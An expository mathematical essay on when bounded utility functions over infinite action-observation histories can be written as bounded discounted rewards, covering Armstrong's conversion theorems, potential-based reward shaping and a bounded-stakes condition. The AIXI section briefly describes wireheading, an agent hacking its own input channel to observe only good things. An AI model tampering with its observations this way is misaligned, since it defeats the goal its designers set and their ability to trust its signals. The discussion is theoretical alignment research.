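# Whether bounded utility functions can be represented by bounded discounted rewards

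## Utilities over histories, rewards at each step, and what it means for one to represent the other

A utility function and a reward function are two ways of specifying what an agent should achieve. In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each complete outcome, and a rational agent maximises the expected value of that number. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the agent receives a number called the reward at every step and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. If the interaction stops after a known number of steps, the two are nearly equivalent, because a designer can set every reward to zero except the last, which equals the whole utility. If the interaction never stops, there is no last step at which to give that reward. Some utility functions whose values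 all lie between 0 and 1 then need rewards that grow without limit, and others have no matching reward function.

### Histories, utilities and returns

At each step an agent chooses an action and its environment produces an observation, each from a finite list. A history is an infinite sequence of these actions and observations, and a prefix, written h_n, is the first n steps of a history. A policy π maps each prefix to the next action, or to a probability for each action. An environment assigns a probability to each observation, given the prefix and the action just taken. Multiplying the policy's and environment's probabilities step by step gives a probability distribution over histories, so each policy has an expected utility in each environment.

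A utility function U gives one number to each complete history. It is bounded if all its values lie in some fixed interval. A reward function r gives a number to each prefix, and the agent receives that number when it completes the prefix. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: the reward at step t counts γ^(t−1) times its face value. The return of a history h is the discounted sum

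G(h) = r(h_1) + γ r(h_2) + γ² r(h_3) + … = Σ γ^(t−1) r(h_t).

If no reward is larger than M in size, the return is at most M(1 + γ + γ² + …) = M/(1−γ) in size, so the return of a bounded reward function is always a bounded utility function. It is harder to start with a bounded U and find an r and a γ whose return reproduces it, preferably with r bounded as well.

The smallest case with a choice has two actions, a and b, and an environment that produces the same observation at every step, so a history is just an infinite sequence of a's and b's. Let U be the sum of 1/2 if the first action is a, 1/4 if the second is a, 1/8 if the third is a, and so on. Then aaaa… has utility 1, bbbb… has utility 0, abbb… has utility 1/2, and the alternating history abab… has utility 2/3. With γ = 1/2, a reward of 1/2 for every a and 0 for every b represents U, because an a at step t adds (1/2)^(t−1) × 1/2 =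 (1/2)^t to the return. This "halving utility" is as well behaved as a utility over infinite histories can be. Its reward depends only on the latest action, but the definition also allows rewards that depend on the whole prefix, such as one given for an a only if the agent has never chosen b, or only if the prefix contains a prime number of a's.

### Where the question came from

Theoretical work on AI safety mostly concerns agents with utility functions, while systems trained with reinforcement learning maximise rewards. The two traditions met early in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, discards those that contradict its past observations, and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards.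 Its rewards arrive as part of its observations. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) points out that the agent would therefore, given the chance, hack its own input channel to observe only good things, a failure known as wireheading.

In 2012 Anja Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with a single utility value for the entire sequence of actions and observations. Mennen thought this only a slight improvement. Such a function can penalise actions that look like tampering, but it still scores what the agent sees and does, and the agent will exploit any gap in the penalties. Mennen proposed defining the utility function U on the program that runs the world together with the agent's actions, so that U covers whatever happens in that world, whether or not the agent can see it. Bill Hibbard also proposed a utility-based agent in 2012. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal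 Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utilities over histories, partly because utilities that users can specify may be useful for alignment.

None of the 2012 proposals settled whether replacing rewards with utilities over histories makes a difference. Heinisch's form includes sums of rewards, since such a sum is one particular function of the sequence. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether the two are equivalent, which would require that utility functions can also be written as rewards. For endless interactions, he found that every bounded discounted reward function has an equivalent bounded utility function, but "not all bounded utility functions have a corresponding reward function", and where one exists it may be unbounded. He constructed the rewards by dividing changes in expected utility by powers of γ.

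Reinforcement learning's version of the question is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the hypothesis's role to that of the expected utility hypothesis in economics and objects that it leaves no room for goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts. That objection applies equally to a utility function, which also assigns each history a single number, so it does not distinguish between the two formats. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the conditions that preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. In their framework, the standard axioms of expected utility are enough if the reward may depend on the whole prefix, but a reward computed from the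 latest step alone requires one more axiom. They also allow undiscounted sums, which makes their task easier than Armstrong's.

### Three senses of "represents"

Much of the apparent disagreement about what rewards can express comes from people asking for different things. A reward function might represent a utility function in any of these senses:

1. Same optimal policy: in one known environment, a policy that maximises expected return also maximises expected utility.
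2. Same ranking: in one known environment, expected return and expected utility put all policies in the same order.
3. Same expected utilities: there are numbers c > 0 and d such that, for every policy in every environment, expected return equals c times expected utility plus d.

It is easy to construct a bounded discounted reward that shares an optimal policy with U. Suppose U has an optimal policy π* in the given environment. We can assume π* is deterministic, because a randomising policy's expected utility is an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which does as well as the average. Let the reward be 1 when the agent takes the action that π* would take after the current prefix, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always follows π* collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the maximum possible, and a departure at step t loses γ^(t−1). This construction works for any discount factor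 and any U that has an optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses nearly the same reward, 0 for an optimal action and −1 for any other, to work out which sets of policies can be the optimal set of a reward that depends only on the latest step.

The trick copies an optimal policy, which may not exist. Mennen gives an example with two actions, a and b. The history aaaa… has utility 0, and a history whose first b comes at step n has utility 1 − 1/n. No policy is optimal, because waiting one more step before choosing b always increases utility, but never choosing b gives 0. An agent that always picks the action that keeps the highest utilities within reach will choose a forever. Mennen's remedy is to require that if a sequence of histories agrees with h for longer and longer, their utilities approach the utility of h. Wyeth and Hutter impose the same condition, which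 they call continuity, to guarantee that their generalised AIXI has an optimal policy. Without it, an agent can still choose a policy whose expected utility is within a tiny amount of the supremum and then stick to it.

In the first sense, then, a positive answer is nearly trivial, because whoever writes the reward must already know the optimal policy and so must have done all the planning before the agent starts. The same construction would "represent" the goals of a thermostat or of a random string of actions. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, makes the same point for agents that are uncertain about their environment. If rewards may depend on the observed past, then for any policy and any prior, some reward function makes that policy optimal under that prior, so being optimal for some such reward does not distinguish intelligent behaviour from unintelligent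 behaviour. Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals by behaviour, because in their view the only computation left is carrying out the policy that defines the goal.

A reward for each action that follows the optimal policy can also misrank suboptimal histories. Let U be 1 for aaaa… and 0 for every other history. The optimal policy is to choose a forever, so the reward is 1 for each a and 0 for each b. With γ = 1/2, the returns are 2 for aaaa…, 1 for abbb… and 0 for bbbb…. This reward has the right optimum but ranks abbb… above bbbb…, even though U is 0 for both.

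How a reward ranks suboptimal policies matters when the agent falls short of the best one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid world that has a goal square and a fire square. The task "reach the goal by the optimal route" does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that idles at the start, though nearly anyone who set the task would. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adds a practical reason to care about the whole ranking. Training often fails to find an optimal policy, and a reward that orders the imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to push learning in the right direction.

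Both papers therefore study rankings, but under somewhat different rules. Abel and colleagues consider sets of acceptable policies, partial orderings of policies, and partial orderings of finite stretches of behaviour. For each kind of task, they find cases that no reward based only on the latest step can express. Their policies are deterministic. Subramani and colleagues define an objective as a complete ranking of policies, with ties allowed. Their policies may randomise but depend only on the current state. They compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, and count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. This lets the designer write a different reward for each environment. Agreement in the third sense is stricter because it requires one reward function, fixed in advance, to work in every environment.

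Two utilities can rank all non-randomising policies alike but disagree once policies may randomise. Squaring the halving utility gives aaaa… utility 1, abbb… 1/4 and bbbb… 0. Since squaring keeps non-negative numbers in order, it preserves the order of all histories, so in the one-observation environment the two utilities rank all non-randomising policies alike. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the first step and repeats the resulting action forever is worth 1/2 under both utilities. The policy that produces abbb… for certain is also worth 1/2 under the halving utility, but only 1/4 under the squared one, so the squared utility favours the coin toss while the halving utility is indifferent. The order of outcomes doesn't determine the relative sizes of the utility gaps between them, but preferences among gambles do. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey saw in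 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about an agent's utility than the order of outcomes does, and John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published it with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

Their theorem makes the third sense the natural one. A lottery is a probability distribution over histories. In the version Bowling and colleagues give, which covers finite histories, preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity have a utility function whose expected value reproduces those preferences. That function is unique up to a positive scale and an added constant. Uniqueness also holds for infinite histories, because the argument for it uses only three histories at a time.

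Suppose that U and the return G rank all lotteries over histories alike. Pick a good history g and a bad history k with U(g) > U(k). For any history h whose utility lies in between, there is a probability p with

U(h) = p U(g) + (1−p) U(k).

An agent that maximises U is then indifferent between h for certain and a gamble that yields g with probability p and k otherwise. Since G ranks lotteries in the same way, the same equation must hold with G in place of U. Solving the first equation for p and putting the result into the second gives

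G(h) = c U(h) + d, where c = (G(g) − G(k)) / (U(g) − U(k)) and d = G(k) − c U(k).

The scale c is positive because G also ranks g above k. If h is better than g, the same reasoning works with g as the mixture of h and k. If h is worse than k, it works with k as the mixture of g and h. So c and d are the same for every history, and averaging over histories shows that the same c and d relate the expected utilities for every policy in every environment.

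The comparison has to cover all lotteries, including pairs that come from different environments, because two utility functions can rank policies identically within every environment and still rank some of these pairs differently. Suppose utility depends only on the first step and is 0 after action b, 3 after action a followed by observation x, and 2 after a followed by observation y. Raising the 2 to 2.5 keeps the order of policies the same in every environment, since more probability on a is better whatever the odds of x and y. But a lottery that gives a and x with probability 3/4, and b otherwise, has an expected utility of 2.25. It is therefore better than a and y for certain before the change, and worse afterwards. An agent that may land in any of several environments, or a designer choosing where to deploy one, faces comparisons of this sort.

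Requiring the same ranking of policies in only one known environment is weaker still, because the ranking there may not reflect everything the utility depends on. If the first observation is heads or tails with equal chance whatever the agent does, a bonus of 5 for heads adds 2.5 to the expected utility of every policy and changes no ranking. In an environment where b produces heads and a produces tails, the same bonus outweighs all other differences in the halving utility. Matching the ranking in one environment is still a substantive requirement, unlike matching only the optimum. In the one-observation environment, a randomising policy can produce any lottery over strings of a's and b's, so a matching ranking forces G = cU + d on all the histories that can occur there.

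In the strict sense one can tidy the constants away. If G = cU + d, subtract d from the reward at the first step and divide every reward by c, and the new return equals U exactly. Bounded rewards stay bounded under this change. A reward function r with discount factor γ thus represents U when

U(h) = Σ γ^(t−1) r(h_t) for every history h,

with no mention of any policy, environment or probability.

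### Utilities over worlds the agent cannot see

So far U has depended only on what the agent does and observes, but many goals also depend on other facts. In Kosoy's example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She cares about the result even though she will probably never see it. Mennen's utility, which is defined on the program that runs the world, can also depend on facts the agent never observes. A reward at each prefix cannot depend directly on such facts, because two worlds that produce the same observations give the agent the same prefixes and hence the same rewards.

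The usual way across is to average. For each history, take the expected utility of the world given that history, under the agent's beliefs. With Mennen's programs the averaged utility of a history is

Ū(h) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) U(q, actions of h) / Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q and both sums run over the programs that turn the actions of h into its observations. Grouping the programs by the history they lead to shows that every policy has the same expected value under Ū as under the original U. Mennen's worry about wireheading survives the translation too. A history in which the agent has probably covered its own sensors gets a low average however pleasant its observations are, so long as the agent's beliefs recognise what its actions did. But Ū now has those beliefs built into it, and two agents who care about exactly the same things, with different priors, end up with different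 utilities over histories.

In the lottery argument, the probabilities can be objective chances, because a policy and an environment produce the lottery over histories, but here the average is over unseen worlds and needs somebody's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities to be objective chances, whereas many expected utility theorists read them as degrees of belief.

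Kosoy averages rewards in the same way. If the true reward depends on a hidden state, the perceived reward for each prefix is the expected value of the true reward given that prefix. Replacing the true reward with the perceived reward leaves every policy's expected discounted sum unchanged, but it changes the Bayesian regret, a standard measure for learning algorithms. Bayesian regret is the gap between what the agent achieves on average and what an agent that knew the true environment from the start would achieve.

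Her example has two actions and one uninformative observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0; under the other, the values are swapped. The starting state is worth 1/2. With even odds on the two hypotheses, the perceived reward is 1/2 at every step, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.9, an agent without inside knowledge expects a total of 5. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would collect 1/2 and then 1 at every later step, for a total of 9.5, so the true regret is 4.5. After averaging over the hypotheses, the informed agent's rewards are also 1/2 at every step, so the regret drops to zero even though the uninformed agent has learned nothing.

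The definition of representation does not involve regret, so for a goal about unseen worlds we need only ask whether the averaged utility has a reward function. For learning, however, averaging hides what the agent should find out. Kosoy adds that the averaged reward is a more complicated function, so a general-purpose algorithm may need much more computation to handle it. She prefers to keep the hidden reward and let it depend only on differences that observation could in principle detect. For every such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of its current value, even if the experiment is expensive or spoils what it measures.

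## Turning a utility into rewards by dividing changes in expected utility by powers of gamma

Averaging turns a goal about unseen worlds into a utility over histories, which must still be converted into a reward function. Stuart Armstrong's 2018 post *Utility versus Reward function* contains four theorems on converting between rewards and utilities. Two cover interactions that stop after a known number of steps, one for each direction, and the other two cover interactions that never stop. Only the theorem that converts a utility into rewards over an endless interaction requires division by powers of γ and a special condition on the utility function U.

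### A known number of steps

Suppose the agent knows that it will take exactly n steps, and there is no discounting. Theorem 1 turns a reward function into a utility function by defining the utility of a history as the sum of its rewards, r(h_1) + … + r(h_n). After m steps, a reward maximiser considers only the remaining rewards, while a utility maximiser considers the total. The two sums differ by r(h_1) + … + r(h_m), which the agent can no longer change, so both maximisers prefer the same policies.

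This construction works only if the utility can depend on the whole history. A commenter on the post gave the example of moving from one world to a better one by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people, which is bad even though the resulting world is better. A reward function can penalise the change. A utility that depended only on the final world would favour the change, but a utility that also depends on how that world came about need not favour it.

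Theorem 2 goes from a utility to rewards. Armstrong fixes any policy π′, the baseline policy, and computes V(h_t), the expected utility if the agent has produced the prefix h_t and follows π′ from then on. The reward at each step is the change in this running estimate:

r(h_t) = V(h_t) − V(h_(t−1)).

In the sum of these rewards, every V except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

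r(h_1) + … + r(h_n) = V(h_n) − V(h_0) = U(h_n) − V(h_0).

Here h_0 is the empty prefix, and V(h_n) equals U(h_n) because the baseline policy has no steps left to influence. Armstrong uses V(h_1) as the first reward, which is equivalent to setting V(h_0) to 0, so the discounted rewards sum to exactly U.

For example, let the agent choose a or b twice, and let U be 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. If the baseline policy always chooses b, V is 1 at the start, 0 after a and 1 after b. Choosing a first therefore gives a reward of −1, and choosing a again gives a reward of 1, while choosing b twice gives two rewards of 0. If the baseline always chooses a, starting with b gives the reward of −1 instead. If the baseline tosses a coin, V is 1/2 after either first action, so the first reward is 0 and the second is 1/2 for a match and −1/2 for a mismatch. For all three reward functions,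 the total equals U minus a constant. But an agent that cared only about its next reward would start with b under the first baseline and with a under the second, and would be indifferent under the third.

Research on language models uses the same splitting. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and the implied reward of a response is a sum with one term per token (a word or part of a word). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that this does not restrict the scores that complete responses can have, as long as the features used to compute the scores distinguish different prefixes. Each token's term is the score of the text through that token minus the score of the text before it. The proof needs no baseline policy, because any prefix could itself be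 a finished response and so has its own score. The paper's responses are finite and its sums are undiscounted, so it needs only the simple form of the splitting.

### Cancelling the discount

When the interaction never stops, Theorem 3 takes the utility of a history to be its return, which is bounded whenever the rewards are. After m steps, this utility splits into two parts:

U(h) = [r(h_1) + … + γ^(m−1) r(h_m)] + γ^m [r(h_(m+1)) + γ r(h_(m+2)) + …].

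A reinforcement learner that does not discount its next reward maximises the second bracket, and a utility maximiser maximises the whole expression. Both choose the same policies, because the agent can no longer change the first bracket and γ^m is positive.

Going from a utility to rewards is harder, because plain differences of V no longer telescope. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this problem for episodes that end. Its stepwise rewards are reductions in an objective J, which add up to J_0 − J_T without discounting but not with it. The paper's simplest remedy is to give the whole reward at the end, which is impossible in an endless interaction. The discounted sum of plain differences is

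Σ γ^(t−1) (V(h_t) − V(h_(t−1))) = (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−1) V(h_t) − V(h_0).

Apart from the constant V(h_0), this is a weighted average of the running estimates, with the most weight on the earliest. An agent that maximised it would favour histories with high early estimates, even if their final utility was lower.

Armstrong therefore divides each difference by the power of γ that will later multiply it:

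r(h_t) = γ^(−(t−1)) (V(h_t) − V(h_(t−1))).

His own exponent is −t, which multiplies every reward by the same extra factor 1/γ and so changes no preferences. In the return, the discount and the division cancel:

γ^(t−1) r(h_t) = γ^(t−1) γ^(−(t−1)) (V(h_t) − V(h_(t−1))) = V(h_t) − V(h_(t−1)).

Adding the first N of these terms gives

r(h_1) + γ r(h_2) + … + γ^(N−1) r(h_N) = V(h_N) − V(h_0).

If V(h_N) approaches U(h) as N grows, the return is

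G(h) = U(h) − V(h_0).

Adding the constant V(h_0) to the first reward makes the return equal to U.

Conversely, every reward function r that represents U comes from some running estimate. Let V(h_n) be the discounted sum of the rewards up to step n, with V(h_0) = 0. These estimates converge to U(h), and applying the formula to them recovers r. So a reward function that represents U exists exactly when there are estimates on prefixes that converge to U. The discount factor affects how large the rewards become, but not whether such estimates exist.

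### Why the future must eventually stop mattering

Expected utility under a baseline policy does not always approach U. Armstrong's condition for Theorem 4 is that U "asymptotically ignores the future". Write V_π(h_m) for the expected utility of following policy π after the prefix h_m. The condition requires a function f, with f(m) shrinking to zero as m grows, such that

|V_π(h_m) − V_π′(h_m)| < f(m)

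for every prefix h_m and every two policies π and π′. After enough steps, then, it hardly matters to expected utility what the agent does next.

The proof uses this condition to pass from N steps to infinitely many. If the agent follows π, its expected discounted reward over the first N steps is the expected value of V_π′(h_N), minus V_π′(h_0). The first term is the expected utility of following π for N steps and then switching permanently to the baseline. The proof replaces it with the expected utility of following π forever, which introduces an error of at most f(N). This error vanishes as N grows, so the expected return is V_π(h_0) − V_π′(h_0). Without the condition, switching to the baseline can change the expected utility no matter how late the switch comes. This happens, for example, when the baseline always chooses b and the utility is 1 only if the agent never does.

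The same calculation from a later prefix h_m gives the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

γ^(−m) (V_π(h_m) − V_π′(h_m)).

Thus the agent's remaining rewards measure how much better π is than the baseline from here on, multiplied by γ^(−m). The baseline's value does not depend on π, so a reward maximiser and a utility maximiser choose the same policies.

Armstrong's condition compares policies under the agent's own probabilities, so it limits the effect of the agent's later actions but not of later chance events. Suppose that every observation is a fair coin toss that the agent cannot influence, and that U is 1 if heads comes up infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then 1 after every prefix under every policy. The condition holds, every change in V is zero, and the theorem correctly implies that no policy beats any other. But the history in which every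 toss lands tails has utility 0 and the same return as histories with utility 1. If the agent could control the coin in some other environment, these rewards would give it no reason to prefer heads. The theorem therefore guarantees the right ranking of policies under one set of beliefs. A reward function that works in every environment needs an estimate that approaches U along every history.

### A bounded utility with exploding rewards

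Armstrong's main example has two actions, a and b. For a number β between 0 and 1, U is the sum of β^i over all steps i at which the agent chooses a. The halving utility is the case β = 1/2. Always choosing a has utility β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1−β), which is 9 when β = 0.9, and always choosing b has utility 0.

The baseline policy is always to choose b, so V(h_t) is the sum of β^i over the a's chosen so far. Choosing a at step t raises it by β^t and choosing b leaves it unchanged. The reward for b is therefore 0, and the reward for a at step t is

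γ^(−(t−1)) β^t = β (β/γ)^(t−1).

If β and γ are equal, a always pays the same amount. If β is smaller than γ, the payments shrink, and if β is larger they grow without limit. With β = 0.9, they are:

| Step | Utility added by a | Reward at γ = 0.8 | Reward at γ = 0.9 | Reward at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 101 | 0.000024 | about 117,000 | 0.9 | about 0.004 |

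The reward of about 117,000 and the added utility of 0.000024 describe the same event. At γ = 0.8, the discount multiplies the reward at step 101 by about two ten-billionths, so the reward must be enormous to contribute even that little utility. A discount factor of at least 0.9 avoids the problem here, because rewards don't have to grow when the added utility shrinks at least as fast as the discount.

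The value of the remaining rewards increases without limit if β is larger than γ, not smaller as Armstrong writes. By his formulas, always choosing a from step m+1 onwards adds β^(m+1)/(1−β) to utility. Dividing this by γ^(m+1) gives (β/γ)^(m+1)/(1−β), which grows with m only if β is larger than γ. The error does not affect his conclusion that a bounded utility can lead to unbounded rewards, but a reader who relied on his condition would choose a discount factor on the wrong side of β.

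The definition of the rewards for endless interactions contains another slip. For every step t after the first, Armstrong divides the change in V by γ^t, but he leaves the first reward as V(h_1), without dividing it by γ. The return is then

V(h_1) + (U(h) − V(h_1))/γ = U(h)/γ − (1/γ − 1) V(h_1).

The last term penalises first actions that lead to a high value under the baseline policy. V(h_1) is constant after the first step, so the agent still makes all later choices correctly, but its first choice can be wrong. Suppose that choosing a first gives utility 1 whatever follows, that choosing b first gives 0.9 if the agent chooses b again and 0 otherwise, and that the baseline policy always chooses a. At γ = 0.8, a earns 1 at the first step and nothing later. Choosing b twice earns 0 at the first step and 0.9/0.8² ≈ 1.41 at the second, which the discount reduces to 1.125. This is more than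 1, so the agent chooses b and gets utility 0.9 instead of 1. If the first reward is also divided by γ, a earns 1.25 and the agent chooses it. Using the exponent −(t−1) at every step, as in the derivation above, also corrects the choice.

### Choosing the baseline, and doing without one

Any baseline policy works if U satisfies Armstrong's condition, but different baselines distribute the rewards differently. In the β example, the baseline "always b" gives a reward of β(β/γ)^(t−1) for a at step t and 0 for b. With "always a" as the baseline, V starts at β/(1−β) and falls by β^t whenever the agent chooses b at step t, so a gets 0 and b gets −β(β/γ)^(t−1). If the baseline tosses a fair coin at every step, a gets half of β(β/γ)^(t−1) and b loses the same amount.

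"Always a" is also the optimal policy. When the baseline is optimal, an optimal action has an expected reward of 0 and any other action has a negative one, so an agent can find an optimal action by looking one step ahead. The designer must already have solved the planning problem to define these rewards, as with the trivial reward that gives 1 for following the optimal policy. But unlike the trivial reward, these penalties reflect how much expected utility each mistake loses, so the rewards also rank imperfect policies correctly.

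Even for a simple baseline, V is an expected value over everything the environment might do. Armstrong notes that his equivalences require exact values and so hold only for "logically omniscient agents", which know every logical consequence of their beliefs. For a utility over histories, this caveat is stronger than necessary. Suppose the value of V(h_3) is too high by 0.1. The reward at step 3 is then too high by 0.1/γ² and the reward at step 4 too low by 0.1/γ³, and in the return these errors become +0.1 and −0.1. Intermediate errors cancel as long as the estimates still approach U and the agent subtracts at each step the same number it added at the step before. If the agent revises its estimate for a prefix between two steps, the errors no longer cancel, and the revision stays in the return. If the original goal concerns unseen worlds, U is itself an average under the agent's beliefs,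 and the caveat applies in full to U, the limit that the estimates must approach.

For a utility that is given directly on histories, one can avoid probabilities altogether. After each prefix h_n, take the highest and the lowest utility still possible over all continuations (strictly, the supremum and the infimum), and let V(h_n) be the midpoint between them. The highest minus the lowest is the spread, D(h_n). Every history h that continues h_n satisfies

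|U(h) − V(h_n)| ≤ D(h_n)/2.

The spread shrinks to zero along every history exactly when U satisfies the continuity condition that Mennen imposes, as do Wyeth and Hutter. The midpoint then approaches U on every history, so the return equals U minus the initial midpoint in every environment, whatever the agent believes. In the β example with β = 0.9, the possible utilities initially run from 0 to 9, so the midpoint is 4.5. Choosing a at the first step raises the lowest possible utility to 0.9 and the midpoint to 4.95, while choosing b lowers the highest to 8.1 and the midpoint to 4.05. The first reward is therefore 0.45 or −0.45, and later rewards also match those of the coin-tossing baseline.

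The range of possible utilities never widens as the prefix grows, so the midpoint moves at step t by at most half the drop in spread, (D(h_(t−1)) − D(h_t))/2. How fast the spread shrinks therefore limits the size of the rewards. However, the midpoint ignores how likely each outcome is, so ruling out an almost impossible disaster can produce as large a reward as ruling out a probable one. An expected value would be more informative during learning, if the agent could compute it.

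### Potential-based reward shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already used differences of this form to guide learning. Designers often speed up training by adding rewards to an existing reward function, a practice called reward shaping, but a careless addition can change what the agent learns to do. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

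Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such failures. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Optimal policies stay optimal even if the potential is a rough guess. For a grid world in which moves succeed with probability 0.8, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the total undiscounted reward on the way there. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment or the original reward, only additions of this form are guaranteed to keep optimal policies optimal.

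Armstrong's rewards have the same form. With the potential Φ(h_t) = γ^(−t) V(h_t),

γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_(t−1)) = γ^(−(t−1)) (V(h_t) − V(h_(t−1))) = r(h_t).

This potential depends on the time and on the whole prefix. Neither dependence alone prevents the theorem from applying. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the theorem to potentials that change over time, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to potentials on histories of states. But this appears to lead to a contradiction. Armstrong's construction adds these terms to a reward of zero, under which every policy is optimal. If shaping never changes the optimal policies, every policy should still be optimal, and the rewards could not represent U.

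The contradiction disappears once one keeps track of the end of the sum. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), shaping changes the return over T steps from G to

G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The starting potential is the same for every policy, and the end term γ^T Φ(s_T) vanishes as T grows if γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded, so shaping usually doesn't change how policies rank. Armstrong's potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks, so the end term is γ^T γ^(−T) V(h_T) = V(h_T), which approaches U(h) instead of vanishing. This happens even when the rewards are small, as in the β example at γ = 0.95. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the interaction has a last step, the usual guarantee requires a potential of zero in terminal states, but in Theorem 2 the final potential is U itself.

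The end term also matters more than the signs of individual rewards. With γ = 0.9, a constant potential of −10 adds a reward of 1 at every step forever. Every agent receives this reward, whether or not it moves in circles, so the discounted total is 10 for all of them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by explaining that a cycle can produce positive shaping rewards at every transition, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping if the potential is bounded.

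Changing the baseline, on the other hand, is ordinary, harmless shaping. If V_1 and V_2 are two running estimates that both approach U, their rewards differ by the shaping term with potential γ^(−t) (V_1(h_t) − V_2(h_t)). Its discounted end term is V_1(h_T) − V_2(h_T), which goes to zero, so the two returns differ only by the constant V_1(h_0) − V_2(h_0). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the corresponding result for rewards on transitions between states. Apart from changes to transitions that can never occur, the returns of two reward functions differ by a constant exactly when the reward functions differ by potential shaping with that constant as the initial potential.

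## When the rewards stay bounded

Dividing by powers of γ gave the β example exploding rewards at γ = 0.8 and fading ones at γ = 0.95, although the utility was the same. What matters is how quickly the spread D(h_n), the range of utility still open after h_n, shrinks compared with γ^n. The exact condition is:

*A bounded utility U equals a constant plus a γ-discounted sum of bounded rewards if and only if there is a number C such that D(h_n) ≤ Cγ^n for every prefix h_n.*

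The effect that later actions and observations can have on the outcome must shrink at least as fast as γ^n. As before, a designer can include the constant in the first reward.

### Proof of the condition

Suppose first that U is a constant plus a discounted sum of rewards, none larger than B in size. Two histories that share the prefix h_n have the same first n rewards, so their utilities differ only through the rewards from step n+1 onwards. For each history, those later rewards add up to at most

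Bγ^n + Bγ^(n+1) + Bγ^(n+2) + … = Bγ^n/(1−γ)

in size. The two utilities therefore differ by at most 2Bγ^n/(1−γ), and the condition holds with C = 2B/(1−γ).

For the other direction, suppose D(h_n) ≤ Cγ^n for every prefix, and let the running estimate V(h_n) be the midpoint of the possible utilities. Since the spread shrinks to zero, the return of the resulting rewards is U(h) − V(h_0), as shown earlier. At step t the midpoint moves by at most half the previous spread, and so by at most Cγ^(t−1)/2. Dividing by γ^(t−1) gives a reward with absolute value at most C/2.

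Expected utility under a baseline policy would work almost as well as the midpoint. Under any policy and any beliefs, expected utility lies between the lowest and highest utilities still possible. The estimates before and after step t therefore both lie in the range possible after h_(t−1), so the reward is at most C in size instead of C/2. This means the rewards stay bounded under every baseline policy if the condition holds, and under none if it fails, since the first half of the proof covers every reward function.

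The ratio D(h_n)/γ^n has a meaning of its own. After the prefix h_n, an agent that counts its next reward at face value looks ahead to the remaining return

r(h_(n+1)) + γ r(h_(n+2)) + γ² r(h_(n+3)) + …

U includes this sum multiplied by γ^n, and h_n fixes the rest of U. So for every reward function that represents U, the highest possible remaining return minus the lowest is exactly D(h_n)/γ^n. We call this ratio the stakes after h_n. The condition is that the stakes never exceed some fixed number, and the smallest C that works is the supremum of the stakes over all prefixes.

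### How small the rewards can be

Let C now be this smallest value. The first half of the proof shows that some rewards must be at least about (1−γ)C/2 in size, while using the midpoint as the running estimate only guarantees that rewards are at most C/2 in size. At γ = 0.99, the second bound is 100 times the first. A different running estimate removes this difference.

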